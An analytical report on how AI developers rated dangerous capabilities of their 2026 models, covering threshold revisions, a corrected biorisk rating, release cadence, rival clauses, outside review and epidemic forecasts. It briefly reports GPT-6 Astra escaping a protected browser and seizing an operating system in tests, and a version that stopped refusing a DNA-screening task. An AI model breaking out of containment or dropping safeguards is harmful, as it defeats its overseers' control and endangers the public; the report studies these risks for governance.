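| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | CB-1 | Likely reached | Very low but not negligible |
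| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | CB-1 | Treated as reached | Low, in the August report |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | CB-2 | Not reached | Low, with substantial uncertainty, in the August report |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cyber | Reached | Sufficiently minimised |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-2 | Not reached | – |

The August ratings appear in a news item carried by Webull. Under its own rule, OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until it judges the risk sufficiently minimised. Releasing such a model therefore implies a favourable rating of residual risk, so the last column is less informative for OpenAI than for Anthropic.

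"Reached" can also mean different things. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for European and Californian regulators, OpenAI explains that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Several entries from 2025 are of this kind. They show that the developers' tests could no longer rule out danger, which is weaker evidence than a demonstration of it.

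GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a positive finding. OpenAI reported that Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and that it combined several unknown flaws to take full control of an operating system. OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" such systems, so the company had to generalise from a few examples. It took the cautious option and counted Astra as meeting the definition. Later tests by the UK AI Security Institute support that decision, as Astra broke into a hardened network in every completed attempt.

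OpenAI's risk rating for hacking rose from High to Critical in about seven months, with three numbered model versions in between. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet written a standard for safeguards at the Critical level, and its policy was to halt further development of any Critical model until it had. It paused some training, then judged its safeguards sufficient 25 days after first warning that Astra might be Critical. In the post announcing this decision, OpenAI also said the safeguards had to stop malicious users from developing new exploits or running whole attacks, and quickly contain a model that acted without permission. When capability grows this fast, a company may have to design its strictest safeguards for a model it already has.

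### A corrected rating

In August 2026 Anthropic changed its February risk rating for known weapons from very low to low, because it had learned that its biological classifiers had not been running for contractors. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the risk report, calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

The February rating of Claude Opus 4.6 combined a judgement about the model with an assumption about its safeguards. The assumption was wrong, though the model itself had not become more dangerous since then. Anthropic had also used the old rating for Mythos Preview in April. If a developer reuses its reasoning for later models, one mistake can affect several ratings before anyone finds it, and more of them if releases are frequent.

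It is hard to say how large the correction was. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. The August report does give some figures for novel weapons, which thezvi sets out. They describe three events that would all have to happen:

- A well-resourced group tries to make an unprecedentedly dangerous weapon (1% to 10% for each group).
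- The attempt succeeds (1% to 10%).
- Somebody uses or accidentally releases the weapon within a decade (5% to 20%).

Multiplying the lowest figures gives a chance of 1 in 200,000 per group, and multiplying the highest gives 1 in 500. Anthropic's totals range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit if about ten groups were able to try.

The highest total is 400 times the lowest. A chance near the top of that range would be serious even if it were rated "low", because that word describes the probability and not the size of the expected loss. One in 50 per decade is about 0.2% a year. Anthropic notes that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it expects a novel weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19 did. At ten times the damage, a 0.2% annual chance would imply twice the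 expected damage of the 1% case.

Thezvi also doubts the inputs. Thezvi sees historical reasons to expect more attempts by large states and more accidental releases than these ranges suggest, and argues that the chance of success depends on how much help AI provides. Unlike a novice group, which needs help with every step, an expert team may need help with only one, so Thezvi also questions Anthropic's view that a single conversation with a model is unlikely to make much difference.

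### Learning, or a weaker commitment

Anthropic has changed its threshold for novel weapons at least twice. Its 2025 policy referred to substantial uplift for state programmes with moderate resources and expert teams, and a later version referred to AI that could "significantly help" threat actors. The Next Web reported that, by August 2026, the threshold covered AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

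Anthropic's description of its models changed over the same period. In February it judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to well-resourced groups seeking novel weapons. In June it wrote in the Mythos 5 system card that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In its August report, Anthropic concluded that its models may provide significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The "significantly help" wording, read literally, would probably have covered Mythos 5.

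The argument for the change is that the old wording was too broad. A model that saves a biologist a week of reading significantly helps an expert, but so does a good textbook or a search engine. If the real obstacle to a novel weapon is a shortage of people with rare skills, the threshold should depend on whether a model can do those people's work. Developers also wrote the first thresholds before they had run many uplift trials or seen capable models in use, and they have presumably learned something since. Thezvi criticizes the change but worries less about AI that speeds up work than about AI that enables people to do what they otherwise could not, which is close to the idea behind the new wording.

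Developers also have a legal reason to revise thresholds. The European Union's code of practice, as METR quotes it, requires them to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. The highest of the three cyber tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is worded almost the same as the company's Critical threshold. Once OpenAI rated Astra Critical, that version of the framework had no unreached cyber tier, and OpenAI would have needed to write a new one. Unlike redefining a tier, which can remove old commitments, adding a higher one leaves them in place.

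The argument against the change is that companies commit to thresholds in advance because they expect commercial pressure when they reach them. If a company can redefine a threshold as its models approach it, the commitment restrains it least under that pressure. Thezvi accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones, but argues that this should require much stronger evidence when a decision is pending, and that companies should accept some disadvantage from keeping a rule they have come to think mistaken. The new wording also covers only one route to a weapon. A model might help in another way, for example by simplifying a process so much that it no longer needs rare skills.

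The definition matters for safeguards because a finding that a model had reached CB-2 would have increased the pressure for protection against experts. In February, the only current protection Anthropic listed against novel weapons was continued monitoring of capabilities, with classifiers as a later possibility. Anthropic designed its existing biological classifier to stop novices, and in real cases it blocked little of the work of trained scientists.

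Anthropic has done more than the minimum. Thezvi describes the biological restrictions that came with Mythos 5 as "draconian", but The Next Web reports that Anthropic also loosened biological safeguards on one public model in 2026. Thezvi now expects leading developers to ignore a threshold if a model crosses it harmlessly, and to act on an obvious danger even if no threshold covers it. That may produce sensible decisions, but outsiders then have to trust the company's judgement instead of checking its conduct against a rule. Anthropic could reduce this problem by rating each new model against both the old and the new wording for a year or so.

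### When a new version needs a new assessment

OpenAI's policy requires an assessment of every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only staff use them, and major changes to an existing model's availability, such as publishing its weights. Incremental updates and distilled models need an assessment if their capability rises unexpectedly and significantly.

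Anthropic assesses models in its system cards and publishes a company-wide risk report every three to six months. In the first seven months of 2026, it released a model better than its previous best every 49 days on average, so two to four such models could appear between reports. The August report, for example, covered events up to 15 July, and 18 days after publishing it, Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Anthropic therefore includes a section in its system cards on how the new model changes the latest risk report.

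Under the EU code, a developer has to assess a model before putting it on the European market and update its report when something materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risk. More training or access to new tools could do this. OpenAI records in advance the foreseeable conditions that could undermine its reasons. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. The law also requires a public report with every new frontier model and every "substantially modified" version, but lets the developer explain how it decides what is substantial.

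Releasing in small steps is unlikely to get around these rules if the developer tests every version against a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is twice the current capability and each release is 34% more capable than the last. The second release reaches 1.8 times the starting level and stays below the threshold. The third reaches 2.4 times and crosses it, as a single release with the same total gain would.

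The danger comes from untested updates. If the second release in this example received three updates of 10% each, it would also reach 2.4 times the starting level, though no single update would look significant. OpenAI's rule for incremental updates is partly circular, since the company can't know that a gain is unexpectedly large unless it measures it. Running automated tests on every update would solve most of this problem, and OpenAI designed its automated tests partly for frequent releases.

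Capability growth between two thresholds is harder to catch than growth that crosses one. Models can improve for a long time after reaching High without reaching Critical, and OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards. Since July 2025, OpenAI has treated models as High in biology, a rating that covers both the first models that might help a novice and later ones that almost certainly would. Residual risk can rise within a level even if the company fully follows its policy. A developer can avoid this by setting intermediate levels or by requiring safeguards to improve steadily with measured capability.

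Capability thresholds also can't detect a loss of safeguards. The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra that stopped refusing a DNA-screening task was no better at the task than its predecessor.

A new product can change the misuse risk of an existing model. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra system card for "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An agent that works continuously may be more useful to a criminal than a chat window. OpenAI's policy requires a new assessment when a significant new feature makes the old one no longer reasonably applicable.

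Models that a company keeps internal are less exposed to misuse, but they can still be misused. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has an internal model, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and has not undergone all the pre-release tests. An outsider would have to steal it or get access through an employee or contractor, as the contractors who reached Mythos Preview did.

### Clauses about rivals

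Some developers' policies let them relax their safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without such safeguards, but the terms differ. OpenAI attaches three conditions, including that it must remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's 2025 policy required it, if it did so, to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI and to press the US government for regulation. Google DeepMind wrote more generally that its adoption of its own safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. xAI had no such clause, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*.

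Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without these clauses. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. Under this ordinary procedure, the policy doesn't require OpenAI to announce that a rival's conduct influenced the result, so safeguards could gradually loosen without anyone invoking the special clause.

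Fast releases by many companies make such a situation more likely, because only one of them has to release a capable model with weak protection. Kimi K3.1 Pro may already be an example, since it refused none of the UK institute's hacking tasks and performed about as well as Mythos 5. Still, a rival's unsafe model justifies weaker safeguards on a better model only for abilities that the rival's model already provides. GPT-6 Astra, for example, could break into a network that Kimi could not.

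OpenAI, however, reported that it had strengthened its protections against hacking with every launch from February to September 2026, although capable open-weight models were already available. This record doesn't show what OpenAI would do if it were losing many customers to a less restricted rival.

Anthropic's risk reports now cover both the risk its models add to that from other developers and the total risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Readers can use the two assessments to tell whether a company is safe or just no worse than its competitors.

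### Outside checks on the ratings

Independent reviewers assessed the published evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1 and agreed with Anthropic that the model probably does not reach CB-2. They had less confidence in Anthropic's method, which relied heavily on the subjective judgement of a small number of experts, possibly fewer than ten. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

The reviewers also suspected that one automated test underestimated the model. In a task on designing RNA sequences, people had up to three hours, while the model had a budget of one million tokens, worth about $50 at Fable 5.1's price. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. If a larger budget raised the model's score, the comparison with experts would be less reassuring.

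Anthropic gave outsiders an almost final version of Mythos 5.1 to check for other dangers, such as unwanted autonomous behaviour. The reviewers found it highly concerning that Anthropic had apparently not done the same for chemical and biological risks. Although the reviewers agreed with Anthropic, their agreement is a limited check, because people who read only the published evidence can find weak reasoning but not results that were left out.

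Outside reviewers can examine a developer's risk report more deeply when they see material that the public cannot. METR (2026) had this access when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on an earlier review, in which METR saw passages removed from a public report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. The same approach would suit ratings of weapons risk, where developers publish least because the details are dangerous.

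Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in governing the company, can request an outside review of the risk reports but had not done so by August 2026. Anthropic did let Mythos 5 search internal documents and messages and then asked it to review a draft. The review, produced in 24 minutes, criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected to the complete removal of an important incident. Anthropic published these useful criticisms, but a model that the company trained and questioned can't replace an independent reviewer.

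OpenAI's policy provides for outside capability tests when the company decides that a release needs deeper examination and suitable testers are available. The company therefore decides both the rating and how much outsiders check it. Government institutes are a partial exception. The UK institute publishes its own results, and its tests of Astra independently supported the Critical rating, but the results appeared three months after the release, too late to affect the original decision.

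### Forecasts of an AI-assisted epidemic

Developers rate their own models. Forecasts can come from people with no model to sell, and they can put a number on the danger. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with a strong record of forecasting. They asked how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028, and how the answer would change if AI reached certain abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, gives these median answers from the experts:

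| Assumption | Annual chance of such an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None, the baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

On these figures, safeguards would remove about 90% of the increase that AI causes in the influenza case. These safeguards include protection against jailbreaks, a legal duty for DNA suppliers to check customers and orders, and a requirement that frontier models remain closed. If open-weight models reached the same capability, the 0.4% estimate would no longer apply, however well closed models were protected. The estimate also assumes that both AI developers and governments act, so it doesn't show what a developer's classifiers would achieve alone.

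Most of the experts surveyed did not expect AI to match the top virology team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, before Williams, Righetti and colleagues published the survey. The experts' estimate for a future in which AI had reached that level therefore seemed to apply already.

A second panel, by contrast, overestimated how much models would help in practice. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict the results of Active Site's laboratory trial with novices. Virologists were furthest off, with a median guess that 40% of people with models would complete the core tasks. Superforecasters guessed 16%, and the real figure was 5.2%. This suggests that knowing a subject well doesn't make someone good at predicting how beginners will cope with it, though the groups were too small to prove that general forecasters are better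 judges of biology.

After seeing the trial's result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people whose predictions of the trial had been most accurate, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. They expected models to improve slowly in this respect, predicting that 7% of novices would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

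The two surveys are difficult to reconcile. The first panel forecast 1.5% if AI met a certain condition, and AI had met it by the time the second panel first answered. Yet the second panel's median was 0.3%, the same as the first panel's baseline. The panels included different people, but the second panel's broader definition, which counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage as well as those with 100,000 deaths, should have raised its estimate. The most likely explanation is that a test score seemed more alarming as a hypothetical than after a model had achieved it. People may have concluded that the test was a poor guide to danger, or grown used to the new ability because nothing terrible followed.

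Individual forecasts also varied widely. A quarter of the second panel's initial estimates were at or below 0.005%, and a quarter were at or above 1%, a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed after the panelists saw the trial's result and one another's answers. The trial's result was a good reason to agree, but people can also converge after seeing one another's answers without becoming more accurate.

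Nobody can check such forecasts quickly, since a decade would probably pass without a major epidemic whether the true risk were 0.3% or 1.5% a year. Forecasters can be usefully scored only on related questions that are answered early, such as the results of trials, and someone who predicts trials well could still be wrong about terrorists. The forecasts are therefore most useful for showing which facts would change informed people's minds. Panel members expected the annual risk to rise to 1.3% after a repeat of the trial in which half the novices succeeded, so they considered practical success in a laboratory an important warning sign.

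Neither survey included a question about the pace of release. Forecasters could estimate the risk in 2028 under two schedules that lead to equally capable models, one with releases every two months and the other every eight. Their answers would still be judgements, but about the effect of pace rather than capability alone.

In their October 2026 Belfer Center paper on the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack, Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and colleagues examined how particular mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. They described two hypothetical cases and made nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. A single attack could show whether they had understood the likely causes, but it would provide little evidence about whether an annual risk estimate of 0.3% or 1.5% had been right. However,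 the predictions don't show how likely an attack is, and nobody can score them until one happens.
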